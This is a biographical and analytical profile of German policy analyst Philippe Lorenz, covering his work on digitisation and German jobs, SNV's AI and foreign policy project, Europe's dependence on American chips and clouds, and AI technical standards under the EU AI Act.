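# Philippe Lorenz: career and work in AI policy

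## Who is Philippe Lorenz, and how did he come to AI policy?

Philippe Lorenz is a German policy analyst who led the work on artificial intelligence (AI) and foreign policy at the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV), a Berlin technology policy think tank renamed interface in 2024. He has also written on technical standards for AI, which are mostly voluntary specifications for how a product should work or be tested. In 2023 he was first author of a paper on generative AI for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, a computational social scientist who often appears in the same searches, is a different person.

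Lorenz studied the labour market before he turned to AI. In 2017 he managed Arbeitsmarkt 4.0 ("Labour Market 4.0"), SNV's project on digitisation and German jobs. In January 2018 he co-wrote the think tank's first paper on AI and foreign policy, and in June he began leading its AI and Foreign Policy project, which later became SNV's AI Governance project. The OECD paper followed in 2023. Interface now lists him as a former team member.

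Lorenz studied law in Passau and international relations at the Rhine-Waal University of Applied Sciences in Kleve, according to *Philippe Lorenz*, a speaker profile from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington. The profile also mentions work on how digitisation was shaping Germany's transition to renewable power. In his work on labour, he held a more junior role before managing his own project. The author's note to his article *Innovative Weiterbildungskonzepte braucht das Land* ("The country needs innovative ideas for further training") lists him as a former project assistant in the Foresight Lab, in which SNV and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large private foundation, studied how digitisation might affect the labour market by 2030.

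### Stiftung Neue Verantwortung

SNV was founded in 2008, just after the financial crisis, on the idea that government, business, universities and civil society had to work on problems together. It turned to technology only in 2014 or 2015 (its own accounts differ). Staff at the think tank, now called interface, write papers on cybersecurity, online platforms, AI, semiconductors and surveillance, brief politicians and speak at parliamentary hearings. They argue that this work is needed because technologists can earn ten times as much in the private sector as in the public one, so ministries run short of expertise and companies with an interest in the outcome supply it instead. In 2024, interface explained that it had changed its name because its work had become European and foreigners would find the new name easier to pronounce.

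The think tank refuses money from companies directly affected by the policies it works on. Its *Financial Transparency* page lists its five largest funders in 2024 as the Hewlett Foundation, Luminate, the German government's commissioner for culture and the media, the Mercator Foundation and Coefficient Giving. Mercator was also a partner in the AI project that Lorenz later led. *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), interface's entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister des Deutschen Bundestages), lists donations first and public grants second among its main sources of income for 2025.

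### Will digitisation cost Germany jobs?

When Lorenz took up the question, Germans mostly discussed it under the slogan Industrie 4.0, meaning the merger of manufacturing with software, networked machines and large stores of data. In April 2015 the labour ministry under Andrea Nahles opened a wider consultation, Arbeiten 4.0 ("Working 4.0"), covering every sector. More than forty associations, companies and other bodies commented on its green paper, and the ministry published a white paper at the end of 2016.

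Lorenz's main publication of the period is an overview of this debate, *Digitalisierung im deutschen Arbeitsmarkt* ("Digitisation in the German labour market"), which exists in two versions. SNV published the short version (Lorenz, 2017) jointly with the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, the political foundation close to the Christian Democrats. In August 2017 SNV published the longer version, which includes more of the numbers and more criticism of the methods behind them.

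In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford set off the argument by estimating that 47 per cent of American employees worked in occupations with a high probability of automation. The German labour ministry then asked the Centre for European Economic Research (ZEW) in Mannheim what this meant for Germany. Holger Bonin and colleagues at ZEW first applied the Oxford method directly to comparable German occupations. They estimated that 42 per cent of German employees worked in occupations with a probability of automation above 70 per cent.

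The ZEW team then analysed tasks instead of occupations, and the estimated share of jobs at risk fell to 12 per cent in Germany and 9 per cent in the United States, where Frey and Osborne had found 47. The team argued that people with the same job title do different things, and that the mix changes over time. For example, if experts judge that software can do bookkeeping, the occupational method counts every bookkeeper as at risk. The task method looks at what each person does, so it may not count a bookkeeper who spends half the week explaining accounts to clients.

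Lorenz went through their other objections too. Frey and Osborne's ratings came from a selected group of specialists in machine learning and robotics, which makes them hard to reproduce, and such specialists tend to overestimate how fast a technology spreads. Firms won't necessarily buy a machine just because it can do a task. Frey and Osborne had also deliberately left out the new work that technology creates. But both teams found that people with few qualifications and low pay were the most exposed. Lorenz thought this finding had received far too little attention, because economists had until then expected automation to threaten jobs in the middle of the pay scale, not those at either end.

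None of these percentages is a forecast of employment, so Lorenz turned to scenarios for 2025 from the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), the research arm of the Federal Employment Agency. The first, from 2015, dealt with a successful digitisation of industry, in which about 490,000 jobs would disappear and 430,000 would appear elsewhere, a net loss of 60,000. The second, from late 2016, covered the whole economy and compared a fully digitised Germany with one that continued along its existing path. With full digitisation, some 1.5 million jobs would disappear and roughly as many would be created, with a net loss of only 30,000, or less than 0.1 per cent of the 43.5 million people then in work.

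Lorenz observed that most German researchers assumed new jobs in other sectors would make up for the lost ones. But a balance near zero can still involve a great deal of upheaval. Counted by occupation, the same scenario showed 1.22 million jobs disappearing and 1.19 million appearing in other lines of work, most of them more demanding. Office and personnel jobs alone fell by about 200,000, and finance and accounting, which had been considered safe, did about as badly as the threatened factory trades. The scenarios left open whether people who lost their jobs could move into the new ones, and much of Lorenz's 2017 writing concerns this question.

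He contrasted the German optimism with American evidence of lost jobs and lower wages. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had studied industrial robots in American commuting zones between 1990 and 2007. They found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25 to 0.5 per cent, and they found few signs that other sectors made up the loss. The two versions of Lorenz's overview treat these findings differently. In the joint publication he wrote that low unemployment in Germany, Japan and South Korea, all of which use far more robots per worker than the United States, contradicted the two economists. In the longer text he presented the same correlation as the received view that their paper had now called into question. The longer text is sounder, because Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American localities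 with one another, and a healthy national labour market in another country is weak evidence about what robots do to a town that gets a lot of them.

Lorenz also drew on a second American study, in which Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn compared job advertisements from before the 2008 recession with advertisements for the same positions between 2010 and 2015. In the regions that the crisis hit hardest, employers had begun to ask for degrees and computer skills in jobs once open to people without them. Firms under pressure to save money had reorganised around software. Lorenz inferred that we can learn little about automation from a booming economy like Germany's in 2017, because the replacement of routine work shows up after a downturn. He expected to see it in Germany after the next one.

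Lorenz himself argued that the Germans were focusing on manufacturing when they should have been looking at services. Manufacturing, excluding construction, employed 8.1 million people in 2016, while services employed 32.4 million, about three quarters of all workers. Factories had been automating for decades, but automation in services had only just picked up speed, and Lorenz looked to the United States for a preview. At Goldman Sachs, two traders and 200 software engineers were running a New York trading floor that had once held 600 traders. Amazon was opening a supermarket without cashiers, while retail sales was the most popular apprenticeship in Germany, with 30,474 new contracts in 2015. He also pointed to progress in speech recognition and machine translation, which put office work based on communication between people at risk of automation.

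Lorenz chose these examples to make a point, as he said in the longer version, and they cannot support an estimate. For instance, he noted that Goldman Sachs's staff had shifted from trading to software without shrinking overall. The examples do support his narrower claim that a long education alone no longer protects anyone. He argued that a radiologist or an investment adviser who cannot work with the new software is in much the same position as a lorry driver facing autonomous vehicles.

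Lorenz argued that government should stop treating industrial policy as labour policy, and that the state, companies and unions should share responsibility for keeping workers employable. He thought the English-speaking countries left this to individuals, which would overwhelm people. He supported the ministry's plan to turn the Federal Employment Agency into an agency for employment and qualification, provided that employers and unions agreed to it. In the longer version he also criticised German apprenticeships. Swiss retail trainees get two years of broad training and specialise in the last year, while German ones specialise early, which he argued leaves them fewer options when a machine takes over the core of their job.

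He had sounded more relaxed in the spring. In an interview of 19 April, *Ich rate, nicht in Panik zu verfallen* ("My advice is not to panic"), Lorenz (2017) said that past leaps in technology had always opened new prospects after an "adjustment shock". His example was the cash machine. It cut the number of employees an American bank branch needed from about 20 to 13, but cheaper branches led the banks to open more of them and hire new people. The economist James Bessen had made this story well known, and Lorenz told it again in August, but this time he added that online banking was closing the branches that the cash machine had helped to open. German bank employment had fallen by an average of 1.3 per cent a year since 2000, Deutsche Bank was cutting its branches from 723 to 535, and Commerzbank planned to shed 9,600 posts by 2020.

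German job totals for 2025 or 2026 are a poor test of what Lorenz expected, even though 2025, the year for which the IAB drew up its scenarios, has passed. The IAB's figures give the difference between two hypothetical economies, and only one economy can be observed. A pandemic, an energy crisis and the retirement of large age groups have since changed German employment for reasons that have little to do with software. Lorenz also gave no date or size for the adjustment shock, so both a good year and a bad one would fit. A fair test would track whether the bank clerks and bookkeepers who lost their jobs found others, how long it took them and what they earned afterwards. By August 2017 he was describing the historical pattern as the point on which optimists and pessimists disagreed, which is a more defensible position than the one in the interview.

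### From retraining to AI

If jobs mostly move instead of disappearing, it matters a great deal how people get from one to the next. Lorenz's article on further training gives the example of a warehouse. Packing goods once required someone who could fetch them from the shelves with a forklift. Now robots bring the whole pallet to the packer, and the firm needs people who can supervise and control a partly automated line. The forklift driver could retrain for this work, but German companies mostly lacked suitable courses, and the ministry's long consultation had not produced a concrete idea of what such courses should look like.

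Lorenz's model was Denmark's public adult education system, which offered nearly 3,000 sector-specific courses to skilled and unskilled workers and jobseekers. The organisers constantly consulted local firms, developing about 200 new courses every year and dropping outdated ones. Lorenz wanted German further training to follow local demand in the same way, especially that of small and medium-sized firms, which employed 59.2 per cent of all workers covered by social insurance.

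That requires knowing which skills are gaining and losing value. Lorenz also proposed a way to find this out in interface's *Kompetenzprognosen als zentrales Steuerungselement in der Arbeits- und Qualifizierungspolitik*, an undated short paper on "skills forecasting" as a tool for steering labour and training policy. Start-ups in the personnel business were already analysing profiles on professional networks, but those profiles come mainly from highly qualified workers in a few advanced industries. They reveal almost nothing about low-paid work, where people would need the most help from government. Lorenz wanted the labour ministry and the Federal Employment Agency to use their own large data sets, along with other sources, to track how the tasks within each occupation were changing.

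France had a pilot project, Bob Emploi, that used public employment data to match job seekers with local firms. Skills forecasting was meant to go further and document in real time how occupations were changing. Job centres, training providers, companies and workers would then consult the results before deciding on a course. With such a system, the warehouse would learn of falling demand for forklift driving while the driver still had a job and time to retrain.

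Lorenz's two-page paper does not solve the hard part, which is identifying which of the agency's records contain information about tasks rather than job titles. Without information about tasks, the system would repeat the weakness that ZEW had found in the Oxford study. A real-time record also shows what employers want today, not what they will want at the end of a retraining course that may take two years. The proposal's diagnosis is stronger. Public money was going to training with little knowledge of what happened inside occupations, especially the lowest-paid ones.

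In all these texts, robotics and AI appear as outside forces acting on the labour market. On 15 January 2018 SNV published a paper on AI itself, *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy*, by Ben Scott, Stefan Heumann and Lorenz. Scott and Heumann sat on the think tank's management board, while the title page still listed Lorenz as project manager of Arbeitsmarkt 4.0. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy* calls on foreign ministries to prepare for two economic risks: the concentration of economic power and the disruption of labour markets, on which Lorenz had already worked.

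## What did he do as head of SNV's work on AI and foreign policy?

From June 2018, Lorenz led SNV's AI and Foreign Policy project, which was set up to teach diplomats enough about AI to act on it. The project grew out of a workshop that SNV held in Berlin in September 2017 with the German Federal Foreign Office and the Mercator Foundation, both of which later funded the project. Scott and colleagues list 21 workshop participants in their January 2018 paper, including four from the Foreign Office. Among the others were Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute in New York, which studies the social effects of AI, and Gregory Allen, who had just co-written a study of AI and national security for Harvard's Belfer Center. Lorenz also attended, as did people from Bosch, The Economist and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch.

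On its project page, SNV complained that foreign ministries had export controls, investment screening and visa rules available but had not yet used them to respond to AI. The project published eight papers between July 2018 and August 2021, and SNV turned it into its AI Governance project.

Lorenz wrote only some of the project's papers. He wrote one on AI companies with Kate Saslow, the project manager, in 2019, and a brief on technical standards alone in 2021. Saslow alone wrote the 2020 memo *Foreign Policy Engagement with African Artificial Intelligence*, in which she observed that European foreign ministries knew little about the continent's AI sector, while the United States and China were already active there. SNV's list of the project's papers does not name authors, so it is not evidence that Lorenz wrote the papers on national AI strategies, human rights or American policy.

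In the acknowledgements of *AI Standardization and Foreign Policy* (Lorenz, 2021), Lorenz credits Saslow with interviewing experts on standards, which produced some of the brief's main findings. He also thanks Stefan Heumann for supporting the idea of studying standards, and Jan-Peter Kleinhans, the think tank's semiconductor specialist, for commenting on the text. He gives his warmest thanks to Nico Geide of the Foreign Office's policy planning unit, who had advised the project for three years.

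Lorenz also presented the work outside Berlin. On 28 January 2019 he took part in an event on AI and diplomacy held by ITIF, a Washington think tank. According to Leibniz-HBI, a media research institute in Hamburg, he and Saslow lectured at Goethe University in Frankfurt on 14 February, in a colloquium on internet research chaired by Matthias Kettemann.

### A plan for foreign ministries

Much of the project's thinking goes back to the January 2018 paper, in which Scott and colleagues took the internet as their precedent. When Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, made internet freedom a priority in January 2010, many foreign policy experts considered it a distraction. WikiLeaks, the Arab Spring and Stuxnet (a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment) followed. Embassies had predicted little of this, and foreign ministries hurried to set up cyber units.

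Scott and colleagues concluded from the experience that a small office for "all things cyber" had not been enough, and that a special envoy for AI would not be enough either, because AI affects trade, security and human rights at once. Ministries would have to spread the knowledge across their departments and give up some older work to make room. They would also need to work with companies, researchers and civil society, who knew more than the ministries did.

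The other two lessons were about method and staff. Scott and colleagues wanted ministries to copy the way software companies develop products: learn about the technology, choose a problem, test competing proposals, run a pilot, and start again using what they learned from it. They thought fixed rules would go out of date too quickly. They also thought the best people for this work might never apply for a normal diplomatic career, so ministries would have to find them elsewhere.

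Scott and colleagues thought diplomats could use the instruments their ministries already had: setting policy, speaking to foreign publics, talking to allies, working through treaty organisations, convening meetings, making grants and collecting information. An embassy that already reports on a country's elections and budget could report on its AI companies too. They also suggested that ministries try machine learning on embassy reports, to find patterns that no single reader would notice.

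They applied these tools to three areas, beginning with the economy. Canada had put $100 million into a new AI institute in Toronto, and the consultancy McKinsey estimated that the largest American and Chinese technology companies had spent between $20 billion and $30 billion on AI in 2016. Scott and colleagues feared that a breakthrough by an already dominant company could create a lasting global monopoly. Countries without such a company would depend on foreign AI and have little control over its effects. So they asked governments to decide when to restrict foreign purchases of AI companies. They also wanted open data standards, which would make it harder for a few companies to keep the data needed for AI to themselves.

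The pages on jobs are closest to Lorenz's earlier subject, and they are weaker than his own work on it. The three authors thought that jobs running AI systems were unlikely to make up for those lost. They cited Frey and Osborne's study of automation but not the much lower task-based estimates that Lorenz had contrasted with it five months earlier. But they also looked beyond Germany and the United States. If robots replace low-wage factory workers in Asia and Latin America, poor countries lose a familiar way out of poverty, and more people may emigrate just as voters in rich countries turn against immigration. There was no common international measure of the problem, so the authors proposed developing one, along with a risk profile for each country or region.

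Scott and colleagues considered autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input, the most urgent issue. These weapons are cheaper and easier to make than nuclear missiles, and much of the technology inside an armed drone also exists in civilian products. This makes arms control much harder, because inspectors can count missile silos, but the dangerous part of an autonomous weapon may be code that someone wrote for a delivery company. Scott and colleagues expected terrorists to be able to afford such weapons, and they feared that wars would become more frequent once attackers no longer risked their own soldiers. They also saw a dilemma for democracies, because a country that insists on human decisions will be slower than one that does not.

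They advised agreeing on red lines, rewriting export controls for technology with both civilian and military uses, and involving AI developers in designing safeguards. They also covered attacks on AI systems, such as altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car classifies it as a different sign. Researchers had no effective defence against such attacks.

Diplomats had a credibility problem on democracy and ethics. Western governments had promoted internet freedom abroad while their intelligence agencies ran global surveillance, as Edward Snowden revealed. AI would make surveillance far more powerful, and China was already a leader in it. Scott and colleagues accepted that diplomats could not write the rules for their own security services, but diplomats would have to explain those rules to the world and could not do so convincingly if the rules were bad. The paper proposed giving grants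 to organisations that audit AI systems and including human rights in trade talks. Scott and colleagues also warned ministries to watch for bias in any AI they used in aid projects, because a system trained on incomplete or prejudiced data repeats the faults in that data.

Scott and colleagues called all this "pragmatic" and acknowledged that it left out the much more radical reform they believed foreign ministries would eventually need, covering recruitment, training, promotion and even the definition of a diplomat's job. AI was developing too fast to wait for that, and ministries had limited budgets, staff and political room. Asking for more, they wrote, "would likely be futile in the short term".

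The authors' own account of the past casts doubt on this plan. Foreign ministries had reacted to the internet late and unevenly, and without a crisis they tended to fall back on familiar subjects. They could easily respond to AI the same way if left to adapt gradually, especially as the authors set no budget or deadline. But an official who agreed with the plan could start on it immediately, for instance by asking embassies to report on AI.

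### How to take an AI company apart

That official would first have to know what to ask for. To address this, SNV published a 36-page paper by Lorenz and Saslow in July 2019, *Demystifying AI and AI Companies*. They began by explaining that most of the international debate about AI was really about machine learning, in which a computer learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. They then broke machine learning down into four inputs: data, software, hardware and human talent.

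Data largely determine what a system can do. As Lorenz pointed out in 2021, a neural network that finds cancerous tissue and one that compares a face with police photographs have a similar design, but they have learned from very different data. Software includes the algorithms and the tools for building a system. Hardware means mainly the chips that do the calculations, which a company can own or rent through the cloud. Talent means the people who can combine the other three, and they were scarce. Scott and colleagues had described how the leading companies recruited them by paying very high salaries or buying their employers.

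Lorenz and Saslow then sorted companies into three stages: early-stage ventures, larger companies that use AI, and AI platforms. The stages help explain why foreign takeovers were one of the worries behind the paper. A government can easily overlook the sale of a small venture, even one whose researchers are among the few in the country who can do the work. The sale of a large manufacturer is harder to miss, but the AI in its products may come from someone else. Platforms are in the strongest position because other companies build on what they supply.

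Megvii, a Chinese face recognition company, is a good test of the scheme because Scott and colleagues had already described the source of its data. They called it a start-up, which would put it at the earliest stage. But it was training its algorithms on facial scans from a Ministry of Public Security database that covered 1.3 billion people. A foreign rival could not buy such data, and most larger companies had nothing comparable. If the German embassy in Beijing had reported only Megvii's size and funding, the German government would have underestimated the company.

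If the embassy had used the four inputs as a guide, it would also have asked who wrote Megvii's software, whose chips it used and where its engineers had trained. Each answer matters to a different part of government. If the chips were American, Washington could use export controls to pressure the company. The source of the data would interest diplomats who work on human rights, since a company that trained its software on police records may well want to sell to police forces abroad.

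Lorenz and Saslow wanted embassies to gather this kind of information, so that foreign ministries could tell the rest of government where the inputs were concentrated and what AI companies were doing. This is a sensible use of diplomats, who know their host countries and can talk to people there. SNV's summary of the paper describes the scheme as a way to monitor trends, and it suits that purpose well. But listing four inputs doesn't show which one a country would be harmed most by losing. Lorenz answered that question in his writing on chips and cloud computing.

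### Dependence on American chips and clouds

Scott and colleagues had already raised this concern in 2018. They wrote that Europe did not make the most advanced AI hardware and software that its industries would need, and that the companies leading in AI also provided essential cloud services. They thought this round of technological change might be Europe's last chance to join the leading group. They were also a little wary of how politicians talked about the issue, noting that "sovereignty" could serve as a political tool to make room for domestic industry.

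Lorenz restated the point in his August 2021 brief on standards, adding research institutes, venture capital and research spending to his list of inputs. He considered computing power and algorithms the most vital, and wrote that both allies and rivals of the United States seemed to depend on it for them. American companies designed the most advanced AI chips, and Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM rented out computing power from their huge data centres. He was especially worried about Europe's carmakers and machine builders, which risked depending more and more on AI that foreign companies controlled.

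The US government had already shown how it could use such a position by putting the Chinese AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence to export certain goods to them. A European manufacturer that trains its software on American chips in an American cloud is exposed to the same kind of restriction, even if the US government has no reason to impose one.

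Lorenz thought it very difficult for any state to control all the inputs, since first-rate research needs people to move freely between countries. He thought Europe should strengthen its "interdependencies" with the United States, so that the Americans needed Europe too, rather than try to make everything itself. It should also manage the dependencies that threatened its competitiveness.

Lorenz was writing here about chip design. In manufacturing, other countries partly depend on Europe. According to *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy*, which the European Council on Foreign Relations published in 2025, the Dutch company ASML controls 79 per cent of the world market in lithography, the technology used to make the most advanced AI chips. This is a good example of the interdependence Lorenz wanted, although using it as leverage would cost the Netherlands money and require the other EU member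 states to agree.

### Did governments take the advice?

Lorenz's diagnosis has held up well. ECFR estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in 2025. The EU was planning €20 billion worth of AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, but these and France's own data centres would together probably provide only around 2 per cent of the world's computing supply. Mistral, the French company that ECFR counted as the EU's only developer of frontier models, depended on American chips.

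The EU was slower to develop an AI foreign policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration limited exports of AI chips to 18 EU member states. SNV's project had urged diplomats for years to prepare for this sort of problem, yet ECFR described the EU's reaction as muted. Donald Trump later withdrew the limits but has threatened new ones to make the EU weaken its digital rules. ECFR concluded that the EU still needed an AI foreign policy, more than seven years after Scott and colleagues had made their case.

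On 3 June 2026 the EU published the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, which deal with the two dependencies Lorenz had emphasised. Most commentators saw them as industrial policy, but Duchâtel (2026), in *The Architecture of Trusted Partner Alignment*, treats them as the beginnings of an economic foreign policy. The EU's powers remain limited, however. The Brussels economic think tank Bruegel points out that export controls are still a national responsibility, so the EU usually plays a minor role when Washington negotiates over them. American lawmakers were considering a bill that would stop ASML from selling lithography machines to China, which accounted for 33 per cent of ASML's sales in 2025. National governments still matter a great deal in a dispute like that, so Scott and colleagues had been right to address their advice to national foreign ministries.

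In Germany the subject reached the top of government. Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron attended a summit on Europe's technological sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025, Neuhann reported for the broadcaster ZDF in *KI*. The Foreign Office had also brought in some outside expertise. Kaan Sahin, a technology researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, joined its policy planning staff in 2021, according to the author's note in *Europe's Capacity to Act in the Global Tech Race* (Sahin and Barker, 2021). Scott and colleagues had recommended this kind of recruitment. But the planning staff had already been advising Lorenz, and adding one more expert there did not by itself spread the knowledge through every department and embassy.

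Diplomats were more active in multilateral talks. Lorenz credited European foreign policy makers with a large part in creating the Global Partnership on AI, whose founding members agreed in June 2020 to support AI that respects human rights. Scott and two colleagues had warned that treaty organisations were unlikely to reach quick agreements on AI, and the talks on autonomous weapons were indeed slow. Experts had already been meeting at the UN for a few years when they wrote this, and in August 2021 Lorenz described diplomats as still negotiating limits on such weapons under a UN convention.

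## What did he argue about technical standards for AI?

Lorenz argued that it was a mistake for European diplomats to be absent from the committees that write technical standards for AI. The diplomats discussed AI principles at the Global Partnership on AI and the OECD, but the committees were turning those same principles into instructions for engineers. He wrote two papers on the subject for SNV, a map of the organisations involved (September 2020) and the brief *AI Standardization and Foreign Policy* (August 2021).

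### Who writes a standard?

A technical standard is an agreed specification. It may define a term, set the format in which two machines exchange data, or explain how to test whether a product is safe. Lorenz noted that a law often restricts what people may do, while a standard prescribes how to do it. Companies can usually ignore standards, but then their products may not work with anyone else's.

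Standards developing organisations work at the international, European and national levels. At the international level, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts, and a third European body, ETSI, deals with telecommunications. Each country also has its own national committee, such as Germany's DIN, whose members include companies, universities and trade associations.

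If a German company wanted a standard for testing how well a neural network handles distorted images, its engineers would raise the idea at DIN, where a "mirror committee" follows the work of SC 42. If SC 42 took up the project, DIN would send experts to the working group that drafts the text, and later a delegation to vote on it. Lorenz wrote that each country has one vote at ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC, although the two European bodies also take population into account when they approve a European standard. Before the vote, individual experts do much of the preparatory work, and their reputation in the working group matters more than the country that sent them. Most of them work for companies. Academics also take part, but Lorenz found very few people from civil society.

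In *AI Governance through Political Fora and Standards Developing Organizations* (2020), Lorenz mapped the organisations that deal with the ethics of AI so that foreign ministries could decide where to spend their limited time and money. He divided them into political forums and standards bodies. At forums such as the UN and the OECD, governments negotiate and often produce non-binding principles. At ISO, IEC and the IEEE Standards Association, companies do most of the negotiating and produce specifications that industry uses. Lorenz advised ministries to follow both, because decisions about ethics in the standards bodies would probably affect what diplomats could achieve in the forums.

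The two groups also overlap. For instance, the European Commission has a special status at SC 42 that lets it read documents, nominate experts and propose new projects, but not vote.

In 2020 Lorenz was pessimistic about getting diplomats into the standards bodies, because some excluded policymakers and others were so technical that few diplomats could contribute. A year later he identified a way in through national committees, which let civil servants join their working groups but have trouble finding any who will. This makes the 2021 brief more useful than the 2020 map, since it gives a ministry somewhere to start.

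### Power, rights and the AI Act

Lorenz argued that standards also affect which countries are powerful and whose rights are protected. Companies compete to get their own technology into a standard, and American companies had led in information technology for years. But China was catching up. Its representatives held a growing number of chairs and secretariats in the standards bodies, and it was exporting its own standards through the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure projects abroad.

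Governments had begun to write strategies for AI standards, and Lorenz compared four of them. A Chinese white paper from 2018 described international AI standardisation as still in its infancy and advised the government to take advantage of this. Under the American plan of 2019, federal agencies were to promote US priorities around the world. The road map from CEN and CENELEC focused mainly on protecting European values and unifying the EU's internal market, and the German one dealt even less with the rest of the world.

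The number of chairs a country holds is weak evidence of its influence, since a chair cannot simply impose a text on everyone else. *European standardization in flux*, a 2026 study by the Amsterdam political scientists Hennessy and Mügge, cites research that found European and North American influence on information technology standards to be larger than China's. But Lorenz's argument depends only on governments treating standards as a way to compete, whether or not China was winning.

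His point about rights is stronger. Almost everyone agrees that AI should be fair and transparent, but engineers need to know what to test, and the people who write the tests decide much of what "fair" will mean in practice. IEEE was working on standards for transparency and algorithmic bias, and SC 42 had projects on bias and on the robustness of neural networks. Hennessy and Mügge ask how much bias an acceptable system may still have, which they consider an ethical question beyond the expertise of standards bodies.

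The draft AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, made the matter more urgent. It set requirements for "high-risk" AI systems in general terms and left much of the detail to harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, the law would presume that a system following such a standard met the requirements the standard covered. Lorenz wrote that this "leaves the door wide open for AI standards".

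For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk, must train the software on suitable data and check those data for bias. The Act does not specify exactly how, so the Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard on data quality. Their experts draft it, the national committees vote on it, and consultants usually check it against the Act. The Commission then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives the standard legal effect.

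If a regulator questions the training data of a company that has followed the standard and kept the required records, the company can point to the standard, and the regulator has to show that something is wrong. A competitor may ignore the standard and still sell its product, but it has to prove by its own methods that its data are good enough. Most companies will probably choose to follow the standard, which makes it close to compulsory even though it is voluntary.

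The presumption has limits. If the standard covers training data but not human oversight, the company must still prove that people can oversee the software properly. Following the standard also doesn't settle whether the software discriminated against a particular applicant. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024) goes further and argues that technical standards cannot certify that a system respects fundamental rights, because violations depend so much on context that a court has to judge them. Standards can still encourage good practice.

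Lorenz recognised that standards could become binding in practice, and he saw this as a reason for diplomats to get involved rather than a reason to object to Article 40.

### What should diplomats do?

Lorenz blamed foreign ministries' absence from standards committees mainly on the way governments divide up their work. Economics ministries are responsible for standards because a country can use them to remove trade barriers or create new ones. Germany's commission with China on standardisation, for example, goes back to a 2011 agreement signed by the economics ministry. Diplomats are mostly generalists and find the committees' work very technical, and few foreign ministries treated technology as a priority. Any civil servant who did join a national committee most likely came from the economics ministry.

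Lorenz argued that foreign ministries with enough staff should take part directly in setting AI standards. He thought they should first approach their national committee, since it knows about the work at every level, and then bring foreign policy into the national strategy for AI standards. Foreign and economics ministries already worked together on export controls, and he thought they could work together in the same way to decide which AI standards threatened human rights.

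He also recommended a working group across ministries, based on a proposal from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The American group would have five full-time employees from the standards agency NIST and one from each of six other parts of government, including the State Department and the Department of Defense.

Lorenz argued that ministries that could not spare staff for standards work should at least have their embassies report on it, or pay specialists to do so. He said they should also give grants to civil society groups that wanted to take part. He quoted Melanie Hart's estimate that it costs about $300,000 a year for one engineer to work on proposals and attend meetings around the world. A large technology company can easily afford this, but most campaign groups cannot.

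Hart was talking about American companies, so the figure is only a rough guide to what a European organisation would need. Paying someone to follow a single committee in Brussels would probably cost much less. But projects can last for years, and even a third of that amount would be a heavy commitment for a small organisation. Grants are the easiest of Lorenz's proposals for a foreign ministry to carry out, because it already knows how to make them and needs no technical staff of its own.

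### Can they join without taking over?

Lorenz did not want diplomats to run the committees, where companies and researchers identify the standards they need and negotiate until they agree. He warned that these participants would distrust officials who arrived with political goals. Business groups still defend this process. The International Chamber of Commerce's policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) calls for "market-driven standards" and warns that national and regional technical requirements raise companies' costs.

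Lorenz also thought standards had only limited political legitimacy because companies dominated the process. Sending more civil servants would not solve this unless a parliament or another constitutional body had officially nominated them. He warned politicians not to expect standards bodies to fill gaps they themselves had left in policy, especially in international AI policy, where governments had failed to agree on a common framework.

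These limits are hard to reconcile with his call for diplomats to join. If the committees lack the legitimacy to settle political questions, a diplomat who follows their rules helps them settle those questions anyway. If the diplomat pushes too hard, the experts may stop cooperating. Lorenz's answer was that diplomats should use persuasion, working alongside the engineers, anticipating where they were likely to agree, and explaining the political consequences while there was still time to change the text. But he conceded that this would not stop companies from using standards for commercial aims.

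The limits are more consistent with the more modest half of his advice. A ministry can monitor a committee without having authority over it, and grants help other people argue their case there. The limits also support a conclusion about the AI Act that Lorenz did not draw. If standards bodies cannot settle the political questions a law leaves open, lawmakers should decide how much bias or error is acceptable and ask engineers only how to measure it.

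### The standards arrive late

The final AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024, kept the presumption for high-risk systems and extended it to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for these models. The Commission pointed companies to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the same legal presumption.

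Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) is responsible for the standards for high-risk systems. CEN and CENELEC had only just created it when Lorenz published his brief. In May 2023, the Commission requested standards by April 2025 on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. JTC 21 missed that deadline and a new one in August 2025.

By November 2025 it had 40 standards published or in progress, according to Hennessy and Mügge, and 31 of them were meant to become harmonised. The first harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026. The rest were still in development then, so the company with the recruitment software had no harmonised standard for its training data.

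The EU changed the Act's timetable in 2026, partly because the standards were missing. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment now start 16 months later than planned, on 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products start a year late, on 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the EU had only postponed the problem, because it had left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems largely unchanged.

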